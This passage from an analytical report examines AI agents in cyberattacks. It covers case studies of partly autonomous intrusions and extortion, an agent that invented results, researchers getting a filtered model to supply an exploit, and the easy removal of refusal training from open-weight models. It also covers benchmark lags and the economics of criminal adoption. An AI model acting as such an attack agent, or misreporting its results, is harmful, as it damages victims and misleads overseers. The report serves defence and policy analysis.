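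### Five firsts and one standard

The five claims to be first are mostly compatible, because they use different definitions. Anthropic's claim was about the first documented attack at scale that AI had "largely" carried out without human intervention, which still allows for people approving each stage. Clark's claim in May covered only intrusions that Sysdig had captured. His claim in July was about extortion, and he counted the technical work but not the preparation.

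*China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) said the Taiwan attack appeared to be the first fully autonomous operation against a government. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) more cautiously called it one of the first documented cases. Google's definition is the strictest on human involvement because it allows none.

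End-to-end autonomy is stricter still, because the agent must also complete every stage.

| Case | Probable attacker | Who chose the targets | What the agent did | Known human part | End-to-end autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, September 2025 | State-sponsored group | Humans | Nearly all the tactical work | Approved attacks, use of credentials and data theft | No |
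| Six-hour credential theft, second quarter of 2026 | Criminal | A human, at least for the first victim | Searched for and collected credentials | Broke in and set up the agents | No |
| Zhuhai hacker's agent, 7 May 2026 | Lone hacker | The agent | Reconnaissance and failed break-ins | One instruction in the surviving log | No, because it never got in |
| Database theft, 10 May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Work after the break-in | Perhaps moved credentials between tools | Unproven |
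| JADEPUFFER, reported July 2026 | Unidentified extortionist | A human | First break-in through to encryption and deletion | Set up the operation and supplied a password | Close |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Suspected China-linked operator | Humans chose the government, agents chose the systems | Reconnaissance through to data theft | Set the goals and built the system | Possibly |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Unidentified Russian speakers | Not reported | Finding flaws through to breaking in | None during attacks, according to Google | Up to initial access |

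No case clearly meets the standard. The Taiwan case comes closest in the number of stages completed, and exploit_agent comes closest to operating without people. This is little reassurance. A victim with 85 compromised accounts is harmed just as much whether or not a human launched each wave, and an attacker who has to do one small task per victim can still attack many victims.

Criminals carried out fewer of the well-documented attacks than spies and unidentified operators did. The criminal cases include the six-hour theft, JADEPUFFER and an operation described by the security company CloudSEK, in which an operator assigned work to a fleet of agents through a messaging app. The agents ran whole intrusions unattended, mostly against cryptocurrency businesses, and sent back stolen credentials, wallet keys and money from mining cryptocurrency on victims' machines. If CloudSEK interpreted the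 operator's files correctly, this case is a stronger example of end-to-end autonomy than JADEPUFFER. It apparently made money, but it attracted much less attention.

In a later case from Unit 42, an extortionist used agents to breach a company's network in under ten hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who described a "human-directed intrusion" in which AI handled the tactical work. The attacker told Unit 42 about the AI models during ransom negotiations, according to OODA Loop's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. That statement would be poor evidence by itself, because an extortionist has good reason to sound formidable while negotiating.

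### How investigators infer what the AI did

The cases depend on three main kinds of evidence, and each can mislead in its own way.

An AI company can read what its customers asked its model to do, but like Anthropic, it has to estimate what people did outside its view.

Investigators who obtain an attacker's own files can see both the instructions and the agent's responses. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that his team could read the Zhuhai hacker's configuration files and the instructions the hacker gave the models. Such files are the best available evidence of autonomy, but they are often incomplete. The hacker had emptied some directories and deleted at least one list of targets before Unit 42 arrived. A log that shows only one human message may be missing others.

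Investigators who have only the traces on a victim's machine must infer from style and speed whether an AI agent carried out the attack, as Sysdig did. They can mistake a person for an agent, because someone who runs commands that a chatbot wrote will leave some of the same comments and formatting. They can also leave an agent off the list if it writes terse commands and works slowly, because it may look like an ordinary hacker.

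The companies publishing these reports have a commercial interest in the more dramatic reading. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the November findings and promotes Google's own AI defence product on the same page. Unit 42's report lists relevant Palo Alto Networks products, and Sysdig recommends the kind of detection software it sells. The details in these reports deserve more trust than the headlines, partly because many of them don't help the sales pitch. Anthropic reported that the agent invented results, Unit 42 that every autonomous break-in attempt failed, and Sysdig that paying the ransom could not have recovered anything. Sysdig also published timestamps and commands, so readers can check some of its claims, including the 69-minute figure.

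Selection bias in the public cases is probably a bigger problem than exaggeration. Several cases became public because an operator, or the operator's agent, left files open to the internet. Careful attackers are less likely to do this, so the public cases probably underrepresent the most capable attackers. Trey Ford, whom Tenable quotes on the Taiwan intrusion, called it "the first one we've heard about", and the same qualification applies to any claim that an attack was the first of its kind.

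Failed attacks by agents also tend to go unreported. Without the exposed logs, the Zhuhai agent's failed probing would have looked like the scanning that every server on the internet constantly receives. So nobody can calculate how often agents succeed in real attacks, or even say confidently whether the published cases make them look better or worse than they are.

### Steps in quick succession

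The cases did not follow the order expected on the gradual path, which starts with reconnaissance and ends with work deep inside networks. An agent was already working at every stage of the 2025 espionage campaign. In two of the spring 2026 cases, agents did the later stages after the attacker had broken in, while the Zhuhai agent handled the early stages and got no further.

The clearer trend is that humans made fewer of the decisions. In September 2025, the espionage group approved each escalation. By July 2026, agents in Taiwan were apparently choosing their own next steps for days, and by November Google was describing a system that ran with no human in the loop. This apparent progression spans only about fourteen months.

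Google's regular reports on attackers' use of AI show a similar progression, from using AI as an aid to using it as an operator over nine months. They are a better guide to pace than a few unrelated cases because the same team writes them from much the same sources. In February, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in reconnaissance, deceptive messages and malware. In May, Google saw a "maturing transition" towards industrial-scale use. In September, it found the more advanced attackers starting to move from simple prompts to agents. By 30 October, Google was advising defenders on highly automated intrusions in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), and in November it said that agent activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

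There is some evidence of a sharper change in mid-2026. The Zhuhai hacker, the Taiwan operator and the intruder in Thailand's finance ministry all used the same free agent software within about ten weeks of one another. Tenable found no connection between the first two. A jump caused by a better scaffold would look roughly like this, because unrelated attackers would gain similar abilities at about the same time. But three cases are very few, and investigators may have found more of the software because they had learned to recognise it.

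These cases show what some attackers could do but not how many were doing it, so they don't settle whether criminal use has jumped. Reports also appear weeks after the attacks. Sysdig took 16 days to publish its May case, Dream published more than five weeks after the Taiwan intrusion ended, and Unit 42 published twelve weeks after the Zhuhai agent's session. If criminals had begun using agents on a large scale in November 2026, most of the detailed case reports would not have appeared by early December.

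## How attack capability reaches criminals

The strongest AI models usually reach criminals in stages. A laboratory first gives a new model to selected organisations, then sells it to the public with safeguards. Some months later, another company publishes an open-weight model of similar strength, which anyone can run and alter. For Anthropic's Mythos models, this sequence took about seven months, from a restricted release in April 2026 to a roughly comparable open-weight model in November.

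### Restricted access and public release

In April 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available (Fortune, 2026). Instead, it gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software. At this stage, the main obstacle for criminals was that Anthropic decided who could use the model.

Anthropic predicted that such attack capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, in an announcement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Access also becomes harder to police as the number of partners grows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*, the company widened access to about 200 organisations in 15 countries, and unauthorised users had already gained access once.

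One company's restrictions don't bind its competitors either. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview within weeks, and by the summer four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

The delay helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. When Anthropic expanded the programme, software makers had fixed just 14 percent of the more than 10,000 critical flaws Mythos had found, according to The Next Web.

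While expanding Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a Mythos-level model. But on 9 June it released one to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this was less than three months after Anthropic restricted the first model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the new model. The public got Fable 5, which has filters that pass some requests to a weaker model, and a small group of defenders got Mythos 5, which has some of those filters lifted.

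A criminal with an ordinary account could now use the strong model, but not for most hacking. Anthropic blocks requests that almost always serve a malicious purpose, such as writing ransomware, even from customers it has vetted. It also blocks work that defenders may legitimately need, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but customers can get that restriction lifted through its vetting programme. Applicants must identify themselves, describe their security work and vouch for their own security controls. Anthropic can also monitor use of the model and ban accounts.

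These filters must infer intent, since a penetration tester and a thief may make the same request. Researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to supply an exploit. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The models returned on 1 July with a new filter. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The suspension showed that a company can switch off a closed model worldwide and repair its safeguards.

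Many criminals put up with these obstacles. In July, Aaron Walton of Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which required more technical skill and computing power.

### What publishing the weights removes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor every user, ban anyone from the model or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this loss permanent. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

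Safeguards on recent open models have done little to stop them from attempting attacks. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, attempted attacks in the British and American tests despite its safeguards. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused none of AISI's tasks in December, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

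Moonshot tried to weaken K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and the older K3 solved 33.3 percent. Removing the material therefore lowered the score by less than ten points, while other training since K3 raised it by far more. General programming skill probably accounts for much of that gain.

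*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its cuts to the model's hacking ability may have met that aim, because Moonshot found that the best closed models were still ahead. The cuts did less to limit the capability criminals could get, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

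Safeguards on closed models might also slow open ones indirectly. The Decoder suggested that K3 was weak at exploits because its training data included answers from Claude, whose filters would have kept out the most advanced hacking material. That could partly explain K3's results, but K3.1 Pro improved greatly within about three months even though Moonshot had deliberately removed such material, so counting on this effect for long would be unwise.

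Governments could restrict open releases. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking may not clearly fit either category.

### How AISI measures the lag

AISI estimates how far open models trail closed ones by giving both the same tasks. It finds the older closed model that performed most like each new open one and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026 it used 70 single-skill tasks, with five attempts at each, as well as its cyber ranges.

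| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | Various | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

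AISI's headline estimate in July was that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models. Both numbers come from GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model at hacking. The longer one is more relevant to complete attacks, although AISI considers it weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges to test models on. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

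A model that is only months behind can still be much less capable. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones in July and completed the range once in ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16, so by AISI's method K3 was about five months behind. But the leading American models had since improved to an average of 28.5 steps. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

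Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is consistent with open models lagging closed ones by several months. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had completed any of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Closed models began completing them in early 2026, and K3 became the first open model to do so.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had broadly held. The three new ranges have stronger security than The Last Ones. Faisal lists the results.

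| Range | Starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside the network | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, with no credentials | 1 of 10 | None, but one run reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Inside the network | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

"Comparable" is a loose description with so few runs, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Average progress is somewhat better evidence that the two models are similar. On Doing Life, K3.1 Pro reached step 20 of 23 and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

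The single success on Doing Life Advanced may be the result that matters most to criminals. An open model started outside a network, got in through a deliberately vulnerable website and completed every stage of the attack. One success does not show that the model is reliable, but a criminal can try it on many networks.

The estimate of four and a half months also depends on which release dates are used. Mythos 5 came out in June, but according to Epoch AI it was only modestly better on cyber benchmarks than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. If Mythos Preview is the better comparison for K3.1 Pro, the lag was about six and a half months. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service in October but did not publish the weights until November, so criminals who wanted a private copy had to wait a little longer.

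### Why a steady lag passes on a jump

If the best open model always trails the best closed model by the same number of months, any jump in closed-model ability appears in open models after that lag. The lag gives defenders time to prepare for the jump, but doesn't make it smaller or more gradual.

In Zero Energy, closed models went from consistent failure to consistent success in at most four months. If open models stay four to seven months behind, an open model should match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. Anyone relying on open models would then see the same change about as fast. According to Faisal, AISI also expects the abilities of the best closed models of late 2026 to reach open models during 2027.

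If the lag shrinks, open models' capabilities rise faster. The midpoint of AISI's estimates of the lag fell from 8 months for 2025 to 5.5 months in July 2026. If that drop took about a year, open models made about 14.5 months' worth of progress in 12 months.

Open models also improve in jumps, because their developers release new ones only periodically. GLM-5.2, released in June, averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones, and Kimi K3, released a month later, averaged 17. Criminals could therefore see a sudden improvement even if the underlying research advanced smoothly.

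But the steady lag is extrapolated from a handful of models. In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that open models largely have, at least on ranges. The next jump might depend on computing power or training methods that open developers lack, which would lengthen the lag.

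### Mirai and EternalBlue

A company that sells access to a closed model can admit customers gradually and shut out those who misuse it. Published model weights or attack code become available to everyone at once, and nobody can recall the copies. Two earlier releases of attack software show how quickly serious attacks can follow.

The Mirai malware took over cameras, routers and other devices that still had their factory passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. Its creators had already launched very large attacks when one of them published the source code on 30 September 2016. Three weeks later, on 21 October, attackers used a Mirai-based network of devices to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach for much of the day. The attackers had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline.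 One of them, a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty.

Someone with the code still needed a server to control the devices and enough skill to set everything up. The hundreds of thousands of insecure devices already existed. The attacks were possible before the code came out, so publishing it mainly increased the number of people who could launch them.

EternalBlue, attack code widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 14 March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the code on 14 April. The WannaCry ransomware began using it to spread on 12 May, 28 days after the leak, and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

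Besides the leaked exploit, EternalBlue, WannaCry's makers needed ransomware, a way to make it spread by itself, and victims who had not installed a two-month-old update. An earlier version of the ransomware had been in use since February, but it relied on stolen passwords and reached few victims. EternalBlue gave it a way to spread without them. Similarly, gaining one missing skill can suddenly make an AI agent able to complete a long attack chain.

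The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, so it is an imperfect example of ordinary crime. But criminals were using the same leaked code to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers by early May, within three weeks of the leak.

These two cases are famous because they went so badly. Most published attack tools cause nothing comparable, so the cases show how fast misuse can follow a release, but not how often. Both releases also contained working code. A language model needs a scaffold, instructions and a target, so the interval between release and misuse will probably be longer for most models. It could still be short if someone published a capable model together with a ready-made attack scaffold, or if criminals already had a good scaffold and needed only a better model.

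### From a model to a dependable service

Anybody can download a large open model, but few people can run one at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, although it uses only 104 billion at a time. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, which is the combined memory of about 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most lone criminals therefore could not run a private copy, but a well-funded group could.

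Renting is much cheaper. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A company that hosts a model can still monitor and ban customers, so renting brings back some of the obstacles that publishing the weights removed. But many companies can host the same open model, so a banned customer may find a less careful one.

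Failed attempts raise the cost of an attack. Faisal reports that each successful run by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Only one run in ten succeeded on Doing Life Advanced, so one complete attack cost about $420 if the failures cost as much as the success. That is still very little compared with a skilled person's wages, and a criminal would worry more about the nine failures, any of which could alert the victim.

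Good benchmark results may also overstate what an open model can do against real targets. In Irregular's tests, K3 made progress on finding flaws in real software but never produced a verified success. Irregular thinks open models have most of the basic knowledge and mainly lack the reliability to complete long operations. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open models it tested in July, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

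How much skill a criminal needs is disputed. Crystal Morin, a specialist at Sysdig, told Axios that somebody with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could run an operation like JADEPUFFER. But researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attackers made basic mistakes, such as leaving servers exposed. An inexperienced operator may be able to start an attack but not notice when it goes wrong, for instance if the agent loses the encryption key.

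Criminals who can't set up a model themselves may be able to pay someone who can. Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon told Axios that underground markets sell altered versions of leading models, models that criminals have built, and tools that make sophisticated attacks easier to launch. Some sellers also offer AI-powered hacking as a service. These accounts come from people who follow the markets, and they don't include sales figures or success rates. Buyers can't easily check whether an advertised model is any good, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

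A seller also has to do a lot of work to turn a downloaded model into a dependable business. The service needs computing power, a scaffold that works on many kinds of target, regular updates and a way to take payments without attracting the police. It also depends on suppliers who may cut it off. This work could take weeks or months after a model's release, which would delay criminal use and perhaps spread it out. But each seller has to do it only once per service. When a seller switches to a much better model, every customer gets the improvement at once, including those who could never have installed it themselves.

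## Whether criminals would adopt agents quickly or slowly

Criminals who can get a capable agent will use it only if it pays better than their present methods. By mid-2026, most ordinary criminals apparently hadn't found that it did, at least for breaking into networks. Sound economic reasons explain the delay, but some of them also suggest that it could end abruptly.

### When an attack pays

An attack makes money on average if

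p × G > C + q × F

where p is the chance that the attacker gets paid, G is the sum, C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of punishment, and F is what the attacker would give to avoid that punishment. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, uses a simpler version without the last term. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that attackers must average their gains over failed attempts too, and that their costs include finding victims and turning access into money.

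Suppose a ransom is $20,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds, so the expected payment is $2,000 per attempt. Each attempt takes $2,500 worth of skilled work. The attacker also faces a one in a thousand chance of a prison sentence that they would pay $500,000 to avoid, which adds $500 to the expected cost. On average, the attacker loses $1,000 per attempt. If an agent cuts the cost of the work to $1,000, the attacker instead makes an average of $500. A better agent also raises the chance of success, sometimes by a lot. In a 32-step attack where every step must succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 95 percent multiplies the expected payment by more than five.

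As costs fall, the number of attacks that become worthwhile depends on how many targets are just below the break-even point. For example, two hypothetical countries might each have 10,000 companies, of which 1,000 have an expected payment above $1,000. In the first country, another 8,000 have expected payments between $700 and $800, and the last 1,000 have expected payments near zero. In the second, the expected payments of the other 9,000 are spread evenly between zero and $1,000.

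| Total cost per attempt | Worthwhile targets, values clustered | Worthwhile targets, values spread out |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| $800 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| $700 | 9,000 | 3,700 |
| $600 | 9,000 | 4,600 |

The cost of an attack falls at the same steady pace in both countries. In the second country, the number of worthwhile targets rises by 900 at each step. In the first, the number stays the same until the cost drops below $800, and then it rises ninefold. Just before that increase, an observer in the first country could reasonably conclude that cheaper attacks made no difference.

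Real companies probably fall somewhere in between. Very roughly ten times as many firms have at least ten employees as have at least a hundred. If payments are proportional to size, halving the cost of an attack doubles the number of worthwhile targets, so crime grows about as fast as costs fall. That growth could be quick. The median cost of a successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range fell by 61 percent from one Astra model to the next, which would multiply the number of targets by about 2.5 if the model were the attacker's only expense. But if negotiation, laundering and the risk of prison account for $600 of a $1,000 attack, even an agent that cost nothing would increase the number of targets by only two thirds.

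Attacks are most likely to cluster where thousands of companies run the same flawed software, because an attacker who works out one method can use it on all of them.

### The case for a jump

Human attackers are scarce. Herley notes that even if there were two million of them, internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one. Many targets worth attacking are therefore left alone. A gang can run as many copies of an agent as it can afford, so it could start attacking these targets as soon as it had a working agent.

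Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* divides attacks by how their costs grow. A spammer can double the number of recipients for almost nothing, but an intruder who has to study each victim spends about twice as much to attack twice as many. Herley argues that such an intruder must find victims who are much richer than average and visibly so. An agent's computing bill also grows with every victim, so agents don't make intrusion as cheap to expand as spam. But they may lower the cost per victim enough that attackers no longer have to be choosy.

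Herley's formula for picking targets shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose one target in 10,000 would pay off, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among good targets than bad ones, which is very demanding. By comparison, in figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it. If cheap agents let the attacker break even on one success in 2,000, a sign that is five times more common is enough.

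Agents could also replace scarce specialists. Many ransomware gangs rent their malware to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins for a share of the ransom. Trend Micro argues that agents could reduce the need for skilled affiliates, according to SecurityBrief UK. If so, a gang could keep the affiliates' share and would no longer have to compete for the few skilled ones.

Global Initiative, an organisation that studies organised crime, argues that criminals have tended to specialise in one phase of an attack, such as selling access to networks or writing malware, and that AI could let a less skilled person cover several. Its example is FunkSec, a group of apparently limited ability that briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware gang in 2024. The security company Check Point found that AI had generated much of FunkSec's code. FunkSec is weak evidence about agents, because writing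 malware is only one stage of an attack and rankings of ransomware gangs usually depend on the victims the gangs themselves claim.

If one gang succeeds with agents, many others could imitate it. A gang that doubles its income with agents will find it hard to keep the method secret from affiliates, suppliers and rivals. Imitators don't need to repeat the gang's experiments, because they already know that the method works and can often buy the same tools.

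### The case for slow change

Most technically possible attacks never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users seem to come through each year unharmed although many neglect basic precautions. Someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit across all of them, so looking for the weakest point in each person's defences can be unprofitable, though security experts often assume that attackers will find it. Knowing the name of a person's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

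Florêncio and Herley's argument depends on the cost of looking things up, which agents do well. At one cent per person, looking up the names of a million people's dogs would cost $10,000, which criminals might recover by emptying a few accounts. The argument therefore explains why criminals held back in the past better than it predicts what they will do with cheap agents.

Getting the money out is harder to automate. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need money mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. According to Herley, a gang can use each mule only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce, and the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Even large operations often earn little. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned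 its owners $2.7 million.

Herley wrote before cryptocurrency made large ransoms routine. A bank can't reverse a bitcoin payment, so the mule problem matters much less for extortion than for bank fraud. Extortionists still have to negotiate with frightened executives and their lawyers, and turn the cryptocurrency into money they can spend. AI could do some of this work. Stephen Hilt and Robert McArdle of Trend Micro describe an experimental system that sorted millions of stolen records and drafted extortion messages to company leaders, replacing weeks of manual work. Laundering is different because it depends on finding people and businesses willing to handle stolen money.

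Criminals also dislike unnecessary work. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) considers an attacker who pays a large sum up front for each new exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but very little to keep using an old one. The attacker keeps using the old exploit until software updates have removed so many potential victims that a new one is worth its price. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit is expensive, but switches sooner if each victim brings in more money or if the new exploit reaches many machines that the old one could not.

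The researchers tested this model on about two million records, collected in 2013, of attacks detected by the security company Symantec. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent still used the same exploit. Attackers also rarely exploited a second flaw in the same version of a program, since the first already let them in. The main exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The published code for exploiting one was almost a copy of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no extra work.

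That exception involves only one pair of flaws, but it is what the model predicts if AI makes exploits cheap. If a new exploit were free, the attacker would have no reason to wait. The system that Google called exploit_agent, which turns newly published fixes into attacks, suggests that a few attackers are already moving in that direction. Allodi and colleagues also consider whether the delays occur because only a handful of people can write good exploits, but they think competition in underground markets makes this unlikely. If it were true, AI that wrote exploits would remove that limit too.

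The model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. It also describes criminals who attack large numbers of computers indiscriminately, so a ransomware gang that picks its victims may behave differently.

Work aversion gives criminals a reason to delay adopting agents, but no reason to adopt them gradually once they start. An attacker in this model keeps the same methods for a long time and then switches. Learning to run agents takes a one-time effort, so a gang might ignore them for two years and then adopt them in a month. If gangs differ in their costs, skills and victims, they will switch at different times, and the total number using agents will rise steadily. That number will jump only if something pushes many gangs to switch together, such as a ready-made service that all of them can buy or a defence that ruins their old methods.

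### McArdle's forecast

In ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'*, McArdle, who directs Trend Micro's research on future threats, predicts the "slow, unstoppable automation" of attacks that used to need skill, time and effort. He says a sudden explosion is not the real risk. He expects criminals to improve today's leading attacks, expand others that used to earn too little, and eventually invent new kinds of business.

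Trend Micro bases its view on three "laws" of how criminals adopt technology. ScamWatchHQ's *The Rise of Agentic AI* gives the first two as that criminals want an easy life and that a new method must return more than the alternatives. Both are good reasons for a gang to keep using a method that is already profitable, and both fit the findings of Allodi and colleagues.

But Hilt and McArdle also argue that adoption becomes rapid when a technology satisfies all three laws at once and existing criminal businesses are earning less. They call this a "nexus event" and thought criminals were nearly ready for one, because AI offered large productivity gains while better defences were making ransomware less successful. They expected a leading gang to prove that agents are profitable and others to follow quickly, as happened when ransomware gangs adopted cryptocurrency.

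McArdle's two positions are compatible if he means that automation will take years overall but one stage will be fast. Defenders would still experience the nexus event as a sudden change. His argument for slow change is also strongest while older methods work well, and he said they were becoming less effective.

Ryan Flores, who leads a research team at Trend Micro, predicted in a company announcement (Trend Micro, 2025) that people would remember 2026 as the year cybercrime became a "fully automated" industry. His colleague Vincenzo Ciancaglini had thought an overnight explosion was as likely as gradual change. With less than a month of 2026 left, Flores's forecast looks much too early for most criminals, though a few attackers now fit his description.

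### What criminals tell each other

Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre have looked for signs of adoption on the forums where criminals trade tools and advice. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later extended the search to 10 July 2026.

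The paper describes two possible futures. In the more dramatic one, someone sells software that does the work of a whole criminal gang, and individuals buy it to run attacks by themselves. In the milder one, AI assistants make programming easier, but criminal businesses otherwise carry on much as before. The paper's findings were closer to the milder one.

AI had made the most difference in businesses that were already highly automated and earned little from each victim or visitor, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. It had helped much less with hacking. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts, and those who tried to write their own with AI often couldn't tell what had gone wrong. Users were very interested in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safeguards, but the researchers found no significant evidence that people succeeded with them.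 The researchers also saw almost no discussion of using agents to run servers, manage networks of hijacked computers or cash out.

By 2026, using Claude to write code had become normal on cybercrime forums. Most of the work was ordinary programming for criminal businesses, and Claude helped most when the user could already program. It didn't make them rich, since everyone else had the same help. A typical user would announce that they had finished a project with AI, then complain that they couldn't make money from it.

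Hughes and colleagues also found that markets were getting crowded. Spammers who used AI to produce more pages earned less from each, partly because many people now ask a chatbot instead of visiting a website. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots. Something similar could happen with intrusions. If many gangs went after the same vulnerable companies, attempts might jump and then fall as the easy targets ran out.

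The researchers found no evidence of major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026. Their study is the best broad evidence available on ordinary criminals, mainly because they read many dull threads chosen at random as well as the exciting ones. When they had a language model select threads about AI-assisted coding, the sample gave a misleading picture of how common the practice was.

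Still, Hughes and colleagues could see only forums that anyone can join, and a gang with a profitable agent has good reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that a useful tool would normally give rise to guides, copies and services for sale, and they found no such market for hacking agents. This conflicts with Meredith Burkart's account of underground markets selling AI-powered hacking services. Both could be right if the sellers work in private channels, or if they advertise more than they can deliver. The search also ended before OpenAI's Astra models and Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, so it doesn't cover how criminals reacted to them.

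In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for fraud. They analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from 2018 to January 2026 on Dread, a large dark-web forum, and divided fraud into six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Discussion of generative AI was common in the communities where people share knowledge and techniques, but the operational stages remained "largely untouched".

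The study also found that 71.6 percent of users took part in only one stage. Fraud is therefore divided among specialists, and AI has so far been used mainly in the early stages. This supports the argument that executing a fraud and laundering the money will hold back automation. However, money launderers may talk less about their methods than people who teach hacking.

### What investigators see

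Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives a very different account. It appeared in July, within days of the end of the Cambridge data, and concluded that the use of AI for hands-on work inside intrusions had spread from states to ordinary criminals. Lotem Finkelstein, a Check Point vice president, said in Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) that the barrier of expertise was disappearing.

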